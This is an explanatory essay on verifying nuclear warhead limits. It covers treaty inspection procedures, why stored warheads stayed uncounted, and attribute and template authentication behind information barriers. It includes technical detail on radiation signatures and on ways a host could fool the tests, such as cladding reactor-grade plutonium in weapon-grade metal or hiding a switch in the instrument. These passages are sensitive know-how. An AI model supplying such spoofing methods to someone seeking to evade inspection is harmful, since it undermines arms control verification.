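At one of the large Soviet depots that Handler described, a detector at the fence could be a kilometer from a bunker in the middle. At that distance, the neutrons from one plutonium warhead would amount to less than a thousandth of the background. A hundred warheads in one bunker would raise the signal to about 6 percent of the background if they didn't shield one another and nothing else blocked the neutrons. Air, earth and concrete would make the signal much weaker. So inspectors would have to enter the depot and go up to the bunkers.

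In March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held a mock inspection at a former military base in Switzerland, with containers in a row of bunkers and radioactive test sources hidden in some of them. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) describes the measurements. In one bunker, the container held a source that emitted 90,000 to 95,000 neutrons per second, less than a quarter as many as the hypothetical plutonium warhead would emit. The detector counted 4,485 neutrons in 150 seconds, against an alarm threshold of 28.

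The container in the next bunker was empty, but the detector there counted 45 neutrons that had leaked in from the neighboring bunker, and the inspectors reported an anomaly. After the organizers removed the sources, a repeat measurement gave only 1.5.

The inspectors had measured the background outdoors, where it was almost ten times higher than inside. By the formula above, a tenfold drop in background makes a detector's range about three times longer, but it also makes the detector more sensitive to sources next door. Lepowsky and colleagues wrote that a background reading inside the bunker, with the container moved away, would have avoided the false alarm. The inspectors had not been able to move the container.

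## Why inspections stopped at the storage bunker

Satellites and distant detectors could not count the warheads in a bunker, so inspectors would have had to go inside. From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's missile bases. By 2011 inspectors could count the warheads on a missile of their choice, but no treaty let them into a warhead bunker.

### How inspectors reached the warheads on missiles

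On July 1, 1988, an American team flew to Moscow to inspect an SS-20 missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus. It was the first such visit under the INF Treaty, according to *New START*, an article by Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but let the Soviet Union keep the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The SS-25 was kept in a closed launch canister, and American negotiators argued that such a canister might hide an SS-20.

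After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from the canister. A missile with three warheads gives off a different neutron pattern from a missile with one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings at a special inspection in the summer of 1989, and inspectors compared their own measurements with these. Inspectors used the measurements only to identify the missile, because the treaty did not limit warheads.

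Under START I, inspectors could select a missile ten times a year and check that its front end carried no more re-entry vehicles than the treaty attributed to its type. *Verification of Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads and Controls on Nuclear Materials* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1993) described the schedule. After the inspection team arrived in the country, the hosts had nine hours to take it to the base it had selected. The team then chose a missile, and the inspection had to begin within eight hours. The missile had to stay closed until then. Under the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, the hosts could open it in its launcher, close by, in a vehicle or at a special site.

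The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that these inspections checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than were attributed to it. A missile with eight attributed warheads would pass whether it carried eight or three.

START I gave inspectors extensive access to missiles. Americans kept a continuous watch at the gate of the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk, checking vehicles large enough to carry a mobile missile. Months could pass without a missile to inspect, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither side had similar access to the other's warhead plants or depots.

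### One inspection under New START

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors needed to check an exact number. Gottemoeller's article describes how an American inspection of a Russian missile base would work.

1. The team arrives at a Russian point of entry and names the base it wants to inspect within four hours.
2. Within one hour of that choice, Russia must stop moving missiles and mobile launchers out of the base.
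3. At the base, Russian officers tell the team how many re-entry vehicles are on each deployed missile there, and which launchers are empty.
4. The team picks one deployed missile and keeps it under continuous observation. Inspectors can read its unique identifier, a right set out in the treaty's inspection annex, published by NTI.
5. The Russian crew shows the team the covers that will hide the re-entry vehicles, and in some cases the inspectors measure them. The covers may hide a re-entry vehicle's design, but they must still allow the inspectors to count.
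6. The inspectors count the covered re-entry vehicles and compare the result with the number from the briefing. If Russia says that another covered object is a decoy or ballast, they can check it with a radiation detector.

The missile in the earlier example carries three warheads, while five more sit in a bunker. Inspectors would expect to count three on the missile. If the crew had secretly loaded all eight, the inspectors would find five too many, and the United States could raise the matter in the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. The inspection would not cover the five warheads if they were still in the bunker.

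Inspectors used radiation detectors to show that an object was not a warhead. Sandia National Laboratories built a new neutron detector for this purpose, and American inspectors had recently used it in Russia for the first time, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018). Nobody needed to prove that a declared warhead was real, because declaring a dummy would only have used up part of the owner's allowance. Under a treaty that gave credit for dismantling warheads, an owner would instead gain by passing off dummies as real.

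Each side could make ten of these visits a year, to missile or bomber bases. A formula that Drell and colleagues gave for sampling retired warheads also shows how much ten visits can achieve. If a fraction F of the missiles carry extra warheads and inspectors choose S missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − F)^S

If 7 percent of the missiles carry extra warheads, ten inspections have a 52 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and fifty inspections over five years have a 97 percent chance. Inspectors need a complete list of missiles to choose from, so this method can't find a warhead that its owner never declared.

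### The bombers and the bunkers beside them

The treaty also allowed eight inspections a year at places that held non-deployed missiles and launchers. These included storage sites for missiles and mobile launchers, but not storage sites for warheads.

At an air base, inspectors chose three bombers. They could use radiation detectors to check objects inside the bomb bays, as Gottemoeller explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomber Inspections “More Intrusive” under New START*. They would normally find no nuclear weapons there. They had no right to enter the bunkers where the weapons were stored, even on the same base.

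New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen wrote in March 2010 that the United States had wanted to count actual bomber weapons. According to US officials he cited, Russia refused in order to prevent inspections of the bunkers at its bomber bases. The 36 bombers at Engels, near Saratov, would count as 36 warheads, although the base might hold hundreds.

Other accounts support only part of this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) agrees that the United States wanted to count the weapons at bomber bases and that Russia refused, but does not settle why. Russia may have objected to the inspections, or may have wanted to keep leaving these weapons out of its total, as it had under the Moscow Treaty. Gottemoeller's Senate testimony that June, *Opening Statement by Assistant Secretary of State for Verification, Compliance,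 and Implementation* (2010), did not mention a refusal. She presented counting each bomber as one warhead as a compromise between the bombers' nuclear mission and the fact that they normally flew without nuclear weapons. She added that bombers are too slow to be well suited to a first strike.

Her testimony does not contradict Kristensen's report, since an official defending a treaty had little reason to dwell on what the other side had refused. But the claim about Russia's motive depends on unnamed American officials. A refusal to open the bunkers also does not explain why the negotiators chose to count each bomber as one warhead. As Kristensen pointed out, they could have counted ten, as START I had for some bombers, without inspecting anything.

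A low number made the treaty easier for both sides to meet. The first two rows below are Kristensen's estimates, and the rest compare them with the 1,550 limit.

| Strategic warheads, March 2010 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, including weapons at bomber bases | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| Counted with one warhead per bomber | 1,650 | 1,740 |
| Cut needed if every bomber weapon counted | 550 | 1,050 |
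| Cut needed with one warhead per bomber | 100 | 190 |

Russia may also have worried that the United States would make a larger cut by moving warheads from submarine missiles into storage, because the United States could later put them back on the missiles.

Counting weapons at bomber bases left out any that had been moved elsewhere, even if they remained intact. The United States counted this way under the Moscow Treaty, and over about five years it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage, where they no longer counted.

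### Whether stored warheads could have been verified

Governments could say they left out stored warheads because nobody could verify a limit on them. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1991, the US Congress asked for a study of the problem, at the urging of Senators Edward Kennedy and John Glenn. C. Paul Robinson, a former ambassador to the nuclear testing talks, chaired the study's advisory committee. Its members were leading figures from the American nuclear weapons complex and three outside experts.

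President Bush sent the Robinson Committee's report to Congress on October 7, 1991. In his covering letter (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), he wrote that the United States "could not effectively verify the number of existing warheads" or be confident of discovering hidden stockpiles of warheads or nuclear material.

James Fuller, who had led a working group for the report, described its origins in a preface to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Reprint of the Executive Summary of the October 1991 Report* (2008). The full report was still classified when the reprint appeared. The organizers expected some people to dislike the report's conclusions and question a committee drawn largely from the weapons complex, so they asked the physicist Sidney Drell and JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to review the work. JASON upheld the conclusions.

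In JASON's 1993 study, Drell and colleagues agreed with the committee that satellites and other national technical means were inadequate on their own. They were more hopeful about inspections. If Russia declared its retired warheads, inspectors could tag them, watch the depot gates, compare serial numbers with factory records and examine a random sample. (JASON had earlier proposed encrypted lists for counting deployed weapons.) But they warned that "One can never count on finding clandestine warheads", and that finding an undeclared one might depend on a defector or whistleblower.

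They then asked how much this uncertainty mattered. They thought that even a thousand hidden Russian warheads would not seem threatening while each side had many thousands. Bush and Yeltsin had just agreed on a range of 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads, which in effect accepted a difference of 500. Under New START's limit of 1,550, hiding 500 warheads would have increased a force by almost a third.

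The difficulty of verification is therefore a much stronger argument against capping all warheads than against counting those in declared depots. Treaties also sometimes covered weapons that were seriously hard to monitor, such as mobile missiles. In the 1980s the United States proposed banning these missiles, partly because some Americans doubted that anyone could count them or find hidden spares. The Soviet Union refused, and the negotiators combined limits on spare missiles with serial numbers, notices of movements and monitoring at the factory gate. Warheads were harder to monitor because they are smaller and tens of thousands already existed. Yet the treaties did not even require the two sides to declare how many they had in storage.

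### The charge that verification was an excuse

*Nuclear Warhead Destruction* (Cochran and Paine, 1993), a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the main obstacle to inspection was in Washington. No American or UN inspectors were present when the Soviet military began moving thousands of tactical weapons out of Ukraine in December 1991. According to the paper, the new Ukrainian government wanted international inspection, and some senior Russian politicians were willing to allow it. American officials had long demanded strict verification of arms agreements, but they now argued that unilateral reductions did not need mutual verification.

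In February 1992 the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, proposed that all the nuclear powers exchange data on their warheads, nuclear materials and storage sites. The Bush administration did not take up the offer. It had argued that nobody could confirm such data without intrusive inspections, which might expose secrets and disrupt work at American weapons plants. Cochran and Paine thought the real fear was that Russian oversight would restrict future American nuclear policy. They quoted Robert Barker, a newly retired Pentagon official, who told the Senate in August 1992 that an automatic requirement for reciprocity was "old-think" and that concern about the security of Russian weapons should not lead to Russian inspections in the United States.

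They saw "no technological show stoppers". They proposed that the two countries exchange lists of warheads with serial numbers and locations, put tamper-resistant tags on the weapons or their containers, and inspect storage sites at random.

According to Fuller's *Verification on the Road to Zero*, the Robinson Committee had shown that physics put severe, unavoidable limits on verification. This made it unrealistic to think that satellites were good enough and that officials were "dragging their feet", as some arms control advocates seemed to believe at the end of the Cold War. Fuller still considered the problem of undeclared warheads at undeclared sites "seemingly intractable", because the warheads were so easy to hide.

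His reply convincingly answers anyone who thought satellites would suffice, but Cochran and Paine were asking for declarations and inspections. JASON's study supports much of their case about declared warheads, but they were too confident about complete inventories, because tags and random visits to known depots cannot rule out a hidden depot. Their claim about motive is harder to settle. Barker's testimony shows that at least one former official opposed reciprocal inspections for reasons other than technical difficulty, and the administration could have accepted Kozyrev's data without relying on it. Neither fact proves that officials privately thought verification would work.

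### What secrecy forbade

Pomper and colleagues point out that warhead designs are among the nuclear powers' most closely guarded secrets, and that moving warheads raises their most sensitive security concerns. An inspector who learned when warheads traveled and how they were stored would know much of what a thief or attacker would want to know.

The need to protect warhead designs is by itself a weak reason to bar inspectors from counting stored warheads. Inspectors counted re-entry vehicles on missiles while covers concealed them, and closed containers could conceal warheads in a bunker in the same way. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to confirming that a container holds a warhead, because the radiation that would identify the warhead can also reveal its design.

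About sixteen years after the Soviet collapse, Bunn wrote in *Transparent and Irreversible Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* that the United States and Russia had never told each other how many warheads they had. By 1995 their presidents had agreed to exchange the numbers. The United States then proposed a detailed exchange of data and reciprocal visits to sites with nuclear material. Russia apparently concluded that such a broad proposal amounted to an intelligence operation. Bunn noted that Russia had accepted intrusive inspections before, as part of reductions it considered to be in its interest, but this proposal offered no reductions.

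Despite security concerns, the American and Russian governments could admit foreigners to very sensitive places when they saw a benefit. American experts visited numerous Russian warhead storage sites under a program to improve the sites' protection, and Russian experts visited the Pantex plant. But these visits gave neither government a treaty right to pick a bunker at short notice and count what was inside.

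### The Helsinki commitment

The two governments came closest to including stored warheads in a treaty in March 1997, when Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at a summit in Helsinki that START III should include measures to make strategic warhead inventories transparent and to destroy warheads. One stated purpose was "prevention of a rapid increase in the number of warheads", and stored warheads would make such an increase possible. They left tactical weapons and long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea for separate discussions.

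According to the Carnegie Endowment (2002), the United States and Russia first contemplated monitoring warheads in a strategic arms treaty at Helsinki. Ideas for START III included on-site inspections of warhead storage. In early 2000 the United States proposed a protocol on warhead transparency and monitoring, but Russian negotiators did not seem interested, according to Bunn. Formal negotiations on START III never began because START II had not taken effect.

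The George W. Bush administration did not pursue monitored reductions of warhead stockpiles. In May 2002 the Carnegie Endowment still thought the next agreement would probably include storage measures. The Moscow Treaty, signed that month, contained none. It required each side to report its total of deployed strategic warheads only once, at the end of 2012.

The United States and Russia each refused at different times. Russia offered to exchange data in 1992, but the United States was not interested, and Russia did not accept the proposals the United States made in 1995 and 2000. Physical limits cannot explain these reversals, because warheads did not become easier or harder to hide over those years.

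### The value of a reserve

The United States had good reason to keep its stored warheads out of a treaty. The INF Treaty required it to give up its ground-launched cruise missiles, but it kept their W84 warheads in its "inactive reserve", according to Cochran and Paine. The Defense Department described this reserve as the country's only way to enlarge its reduced active forces if relations worsened or a new threat emerged.

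By one estimate, the United States could have 5,100 operational warheads under START II and keep another 5,800 in the inactive reserve. Chinese nuclear experts had already complained that the START agreements only moved warheads from active service into reserve. A limit on all warheads would have forced the United States to give up some of that reserve, even with perfect verification.

The same interest shaped New START. Kristensen reported that the United States resisted limits on its ability to put warheads back on missiles, and got a high enough ceiling on delivery vehicles to preserve that ability. American missiles had room for many more warheads, and the United States had plenty in storage. Russia also had thousands of extra warheads, but Kristensen thought its missiles were already close to full.

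In 2010, the ability to load extra warheads onto missiles was mainly an American advantage, so it explains Russia's position less well. But Russia had a large stock of shorter-range weapons that no treaty counted. Pomper and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most of these weapons supported specific missions and that the Russian military, especially the navy, would find them hard to give up. Russia therefore had something to lose from a limit on all warheads, even if it could load few extra ones onto its long-range missiles.

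The wish to keep a reserve was not always decisive. At Helsinki both presidents endorsed limits on a rapid return of warheads, and before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 the Biden administration wanted New START's successor to cover all warheads. But that wish helps explain why the two sides so often left stored warheads out before trying to work out how to inspect them. Obama and Medvedev did so when they set the scope of the New START talks in April 2009. They also had little time, because START I was due to expire that December. Including stored warheads would have meant negotiating access to the bunkers as well as cuts to the reserves inside them.

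## Confirming a warhead by its attributes or by comparison with a template

Even if a treaty let inspectors into a storage bunker, they would find closed containers and would still have to work out whether each one held a warhead or a substitute. Warhead authentication is the process of confirming by measurement that an object declared to be a warhead is one. Weapons laboratories have developed two methods. The attribute method checks the object against a list of agreed properties. The template method compares it with a stored measurement of a trusted reference warhead.

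### What counts as a warhead

Existing treaties don't give inspectors a usable definition of a nuclear weapon. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, describes one as "any device which is capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and suitable for war. Glaser (2023) pointed out in *Toward Verifiable Definitions of a Nuclear Weapon* that no inspector can confirm that property. Arms control treaties have mostly avoided a definition. The question of how to define a nuclear weapon came up again in 2020, when the United States and Russia discussed freezing their total numbers of warheads.

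A declaration of a whole stockpile would also need rules for borderline cases, such as the partly assembled weapons and test or mock devices mentioned in the National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*. The first plutonium bombs received their cores only hours before use, so a state might store the parts separately and say it had no weapon.

Fuller proposed defining a warhead as "any compact configuration containing a significant amount of fissile material", meaning plutonium or uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. He intended this definition for a world with almost no warheads left, where any such object would cause alarm. While hundreds remain, he would also require that the owner has declared the object to be a warhead. This definition is enough for a cap on the total, but a state could still get credit for dismantling a warhead by handing over a dummy and hiding the real one.

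Under a cap, inspectors might not need to measure warheads. Glaser suggests defining what is *not* a nuclear weapon. An object would pass if its radiation stayed below an agreed level, or if inspectors could see that it was something else. Anything the owner declared as a warhead would count toward the limit without being examined, and so would any object that failed the test. But the neutron counts used under New START would miss a warhead made only with uranium, and gamma-ray tests for such warheads need more work. Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, also avoid measuring warheads where they can. They would track each warhead through its records and sensors on the equipment that moves it, and they class measurements to detect warheads in containers as highly intrusive.

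### Checking a list of attributes

In the attribute method, the two sides first agree on a list of properties, a limit for each and a rule for combining the results. The host, the state that owns the warhead, then places the container in front of the detectors. The instrument compares each reading with its limit and displays only a yes or no, while an information barrier keeps the readings secret. In the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, Russian scientists designed a system that checked three attributes. According to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, the container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the plutonium had to weigh more than 2 kg.

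Gamma-ray measurements can settle the first two. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) explain in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* that plutonium-239 emits gamma rays at 640.0 and 645.9 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy), and plutonium-240 at 642.4. A germanium detector can tell these energies apart. Because they are so close, steel or packing weakens the rays almost equally, so the ratio between them hardly changes. But 2.4 mm of plutonium absorbs half of the gamma rays at about this energy, so the ratio describes only the outer layer of the metal.

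The instrument finds the plutonium's mass by counting neutrons. Each gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,000 a second as its nuclei split spontaneously. A simple count would overstate the mass, because these neutrons split other nuclei, which release more, and plutonium oxide produces extra neutrons through a different reaction. Multiplicity counting therefore records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. The instrument uses these three rates to calculate the rate of spontaneous fission, the number of further fissions triggered and the contribution from oxide. Suppose the result is 150 g of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 percent of the plutonium. The total mass is then 150 / 0.06 = 2,500 g, which is above a 2 kg threshold.

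The container can distort the measurement. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated 2 kg of plutonium inside a standard storage container and found that the packing slowed the neutrons and raised the detector's count by 33 percent.

Estimating the mass from gamma rays alone is simpler but much less accurate. A portable system from Sandia National Laboratories calculated a minimum mass by treating the plutonium as if it absorbed none of its own radiation. It estimated 290 g for a solid ball that contained 2,230 g of plutonium-239. A mass threshold low enough for that ball to pass would also pass a thin sheet of plutonium weighing about 300 g.

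The two sides have to negotiate the limits because the true values are secret. A mass limit has to be low enough for the lightest genuine warhead to pass inside its container, but high enough to exclude other objects. At least one project considered a limit of 500 g, a quarter of the Trilateral Initiative's figure. Kane, Lemley and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory argued in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (2000) that warhead designs vary so much that ranges covering all of them would also admit objects that are not weapons. Some systems add further attributes, such as the plutonium's age, the absence of oxide and a symmetrical shape. These make a fake harder to build, but each also needs a limit that both sides can state openly.

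### Comparing a warhead with a template

With a template, the two sides don't need to agree on such values. The instrument stores a reference warhead's radiation pattern and checks whether other objects match it, so the two sides negotiate only how to compare the patterns and how close a match must be.

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) is the best-known example. An earlier Sandia instrument had been checking containers of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, at the Pantex plant since 1994. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe how TRIS works:

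1. With a tungsten shield in front of the detector, the system records the background. A small thorium source inside the detector emits gamma rays of known energies, which the system uses to calibrate its energy scale.
2. Operators remove the shield and measure the reference warhead for a fixed time.
3. The system sorts the gamma rays into a few broad energy bins and subtracts the background. The resulting list of numbers is the template, which the system stores with a digital signature to reveal any later change.
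4. At an inspection, the system measures another object in the same way and compares the two lists.

The table gives six of the 16 bins, from Seager's slides, *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007).

| Energy (keV) | Main source of the gamma rays | Uncertainty allowed in the template |
|---|---|---|
| 172–198 | Uranium-235 | 1% |
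| 198–230 | Uranium-237, which varies in plutonium | Bin ignored |
| 350–390 | Plutonium-239 | 1% |
| 600–711 | Americium-241, which varies in plutonium | 20% |
| 936–1,090 | Uranium-238 | 1% |
| 2,480–2,750 | Uranium-232, which varies in enriched uranium | 30% |

The 2001 paper mentions 17 bins and the later table has 16, probably because the table combines two separate energy ranges into one. The system ignores two of the 16, so the result depends on 14 numbers. The allowance is wide where genuine warheads of the same type differ from one another, for example in their americium, which builds up as plutonium ages.

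To combine the bins, the system calculates a statistic called reduced chi-square:

χ² = (1/n) × Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here Nᵢ is the measured value in bin i, Tᵢ is the template's value, σᵢ is the expected uncertainty and n is roughly the number of bins. The object passes if the result is below 4, so a typical bin may differ from the template by up to about twice its uncertainty. If 13 of the 14 bins matched perfectly, the object would fail only if the last bin was off by at least √(4 × 14) ≈ 7.5 times its uncertainty. Ignoring counting errors, that is a difference of 7.5 percent in the plutonium-239 bin, but 150 percent in the americium bin.

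A few broad bins can give very repeatable results. Glaser, Barak and colleagues used a similar system with 12 bins to measure a 4.5 kg plutonium ball (*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2020). Each of the 100 measurements took two to three minutes, and all of them matched the template comfortably. But they were comparing the ball with itself, and two warheads of the same type would differ more than repeated measurements of one ball.

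### What the Pantex measurements found

American laboratories tried templates on real weapons in about 1997. Teams chosen by a review committee measured more than 30 complete warheads and nuclear components at Pantex. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) lists three systems: a forerunner of TRIS with the same kind of detector, a Brookhaven system with a more precise germanium detector, and one that recorded the timing of neutrons and gamma rays.

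According to Fuller, the measurements clearly distinguished all five types of complete warhead. They also distinguished the two types of secondary, the separate thermonuclear stage of a warhead, although the data were limited. They easily told apart the seven types of pit, except for two very similar ones made entirely of plutonium.

Identifying individual warheads was much harder, because factories build warheads of the same type to very close tolerances. This uniformity helps with templates, since one reference can stand for a whole type, but it also means that inspectors could not tell from radiation alone whether they were seeing the same warhead twice. One team had evidence that traces of less common isotopes might distinguish individual warheads, but would have needed a larger sample to be sure.

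The results are good evidence that templates can tell real designs apart. They are weaker evidence about how often a genuine warhead would fail the comparison, because the campaign measured only about two items of each type (30-odd items across 14 types). Tewell wrote that establishing how tight the comparison could be would take a large population of like and unlike items. The items were also genuine, so the campaign did not test whether the systems would detect a deliberate fake.

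### Resistance to deception

A host might build a dummy from the wrong isotopes. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors contains too much plutonium-240 and would normally fail the ratio test. But the gamma rays come from the outer layer, so the host could pass the test by covering this plutonium with several millimeters of weapon-grade metal. The extra neutrons from inside would only increase the estimated mass, and the mass test has no upper limit.

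A template made only from gamma rays also measures mostly the surface. Göttsche, Schirm and Glaser (2016), in *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier*, warned that existing templates might miss some forms of cheating and proposed comparing three things. The shape of the spectrum would reveal the wrong isotopes, and the total count rate would reveal the wrong surface area. The third, the number of gamma rays at 2,223 keV, would reveal material missing from the inside. Hydrogen in a sheet of polyethylene placed in front of the detector emits these gamma rays when it captures neutrons, and their number rises with the mass of fissile material. In computer simulations, the three comparisons together distinguished a valid plutonium object from various invalid ones.

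Templates have a clearer advantage in detecting a dummy that has the right material in the wrong shape. Kane and colleagues proposed moving a detector with a narrow field of view along the container to record the size and position of the parts inside. A template can include these dimensions because nobody has to state them. An attribute test would need a stated range, and any range narrow enough to be useful would itself be secret, so the test can check only for something crude such as symmetry.

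This precision requires someone to keep the secret template measurement between inspections. An attribute system, by contrast, stores no reference data, and inspectors can test it on unclassified plutonium of known mass. Templates also create a problem when a genuine warhead fails to match. The host may know that the cause is a harmless manufacturing variation but, as Fuller pointed out, might be unable to explain it without revealing part of the design.

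Uranium is hard to confirm with either method. A gram of uranium-238 emits about one neutron for every 75,000 emitted by a gram of plutonium-240, and uranium-235 emits even fewer, so passive neutron counting does not work. The main gamma rays from uranium-235, at 186 keV, are easy to block. Researchers at Los Alamos estimated uranium enrichment with some success through 22 cm of polyethylene, but a thin layer of dense metal would stop far more of the radiation. Active interrogation with neutrons would help, but calculating the uranium mass from the response usually requires calibration with a sample that resembles the warhead, which inspectors would not have.

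Template comparison needs no such conversion, because the object only has to respond as the reference did. TRIS can also use the more penetrating gamma rays associated with uranium-238 and uranium-232. If those gamma rays are too weak, a template can record the response to a neutron source. Yan and Glaser report that an Oak Ridge system that can work this way correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test.

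Kane and colleagues suggested a quick attribute check on some items and a closer template comparison where something looked wrong or extra assurance was needed. That is a sensible way to combine the methods, but template comparison requires a genuine warhead to start from.

### Choosing the reference warhead

If the reference warhead is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass and every real warhead will fail. A better detector cannot correct this. The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a place where keeping a fake would harm its owner.

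*Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* (1991), a paper for a workshop in Moscow, proposed that inspectors visit a deployment site at short notice, choose a few warheads at random and record a "fingerprint" for that type of warhead. A state could reliably get fakes into the sample only by deploying many of them, which would weaken its own forces.

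In the procedure Fuller described, inspectors would choose several missiles at random, as they did under New START, and watch crews remove the warheads. Each warhead would receive a unique tag and go into a sealed container. The inspectors would then measure all the warheads and check that their signatures matched. The warheads would stay in the host country, under continuous monitoring by both sides, so that inspectors could check the template again later.

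Matching signatures are strong evidence that the sampled warheads are real. Suppose 20 percent of the deployed warheads are identical dummies whose radiation differs from that of real ones, and inspectors choose five at random. The chance that all five are real is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, and the chance that all five are dummies is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 percent. Any other sample is mixed, so its signatures disagree. A matching set is therefore about 1,000 times as likely to be real as fake.

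Template comparison works worst for the warheads that treaties never counted. Russia's shorter-range warheads, for example, are in storage, so inspectors could not take a reference warhead from a missile on alert. Kane and colleagues suggested deriving the reference from many stored items that look identical and that the host declares to be of one type. But selecting items at random protects less against cheating in a depot, because the host could fill a bunker with matching dummies without disarming any missile.

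For warhead types no longer deployed, Fuller thought the inspecting country would have to judge whether it had enough independent information. If not, it could record a template from a random sample, label it as a new and perhaps unknown type, and track every matching item through dismantlement. A match would then show only that the containers held the same kind of item. Attribute measurements could also show that each item contained, say, more than 2 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, but a carefully made dummy could contain that much too, using stored plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

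## Information barriers and the problem of trusting the instrument

The radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design, so both the attribute method and the template method need an information barrier. This barrier consists of the hardware, software and procedures that turn a secret measurement into an unclassified yes or no. According to *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, all classified information must be kept from the inspectors, but they must still be convinced that the display accurately represents what the detectors measured.

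Each side checks the instrument for different reasons. In certification, the host checks that it is safe to use near a nuclear weapon and does not store or transmit secrets. In equipment authentication, the inspectors check that it works as described and that nobody has altered it. The first check can undermine the second. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues pointed out in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) that certification may give the host intrusive access to the instrument with no inspector in the room, which is a prime opportunity for tampering.

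### From the detector to the light

Around 2000, American laboratories built a system called AMS/IB, short for Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier. It checked plutonium for six attributes, including its mass and symmetry. A measurement went through these steps:

1. Operators place the closed container by the detectors, which record its gamma rays and neutrons.
2. Computers in a shielded rack collect the readings. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, count four computers for this task and a fifth that combined the results.
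3. The system compares each result with its agreed limit.
4. A data barrier passes only the outcomes to a panel outside, where each attribute has a green light for a pass and a red one for a fail.
5. If anyone tries to breach the barrier, a "security watchdog" shuts the system down.

Six attributes allow only 64 patterns of lights, so one measurement reveals at most six yes-or-no facts, all of which the host has agreed to disclose. The limits have to stay fixed, because an inspector who could change the mass limit and measure again would soon narrow down the true mass.

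A practical information barrier has several layers of hardware, software and procedure, so that no single failure exposes a secret. But MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues observed in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that it keeps evidence from the inspectors just as well. From the outside, a box containing only a battery and six green bulbs would look the same as a working instrument that had found a warhead.

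### The demonstration for a Russian delegation

The American laboratories demonstrated AMS/IB to Russian experts by measuring a classified plutonium item. They wanted to show that the barrier protected secrets well enough for such a measurement and to convince the Russians that inspectors could fully authenticate the system.

After the first visitors arrived, the operators started the system, measured the background and calibrated the detectors. They then used an open mode to measure two unclassified items, an asymmetric array of plutonium plates with a high plutonium-240 content and 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide. A working instrument should fail the plates on symmetry and the oxide on the test for absence of oxide, so these measurements could show that the red lights worked.

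The operators then switched to secure mode and measured a nuclear weapon component. The Russians chose one of the two unclassified items, the oxide, to be measured again in secure mode to see whether the lights matched the earlier result. After demonstrating the watchdog's automatic shutdown, the operators turned the system off. Only then could the visitors approach the equipment and discuss it in detail with the American experts.

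The demonstration was good evidence that the equipment could protect the host's secrets, since the United States was willing to use it to measure a real weapon component in front of a foreign delegation. It was weaker evidence that inspectors could trust the reading. Repeating the oxide measurement showed that secure mode did not change the result for oxide, but a hidden switch could leave that result unchanged and still turn the lights green for a dummy warhead. A visitor looking at the equipment would be unlikely to find such a switch.

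### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative, which began in September 1996, was to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor plutonium and uranium that the United States and Russia no longer needed for weapons. The United States had already placed 12 metric tons of such material under voluntary IAEA safeguards in 1993, but it could withdraw the material at any time. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, wrote in *The Trilateral Initiative* that under the new system a state could not take back what it had submitted.

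The participants decided that the agency would accept classified objects without trying to confirm that they were warheads or warhead parts. They thought confirming this would raise far greater security concerns, and it would also have required templates the agency could trust. Green lights would therefore have meant that a container held at least a minimum mass of weapon-grade plutonium, whatever its shape or origin.

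The developers of the information barrier first looked for a measurement that would reveal nothing secret even if inspectors saw all the data. They found none, so they settled on measuring attributes behind a barrier. The barrier was for plutonium, and they did no particular work on uranium, according to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo published by the London organization VERTIC.

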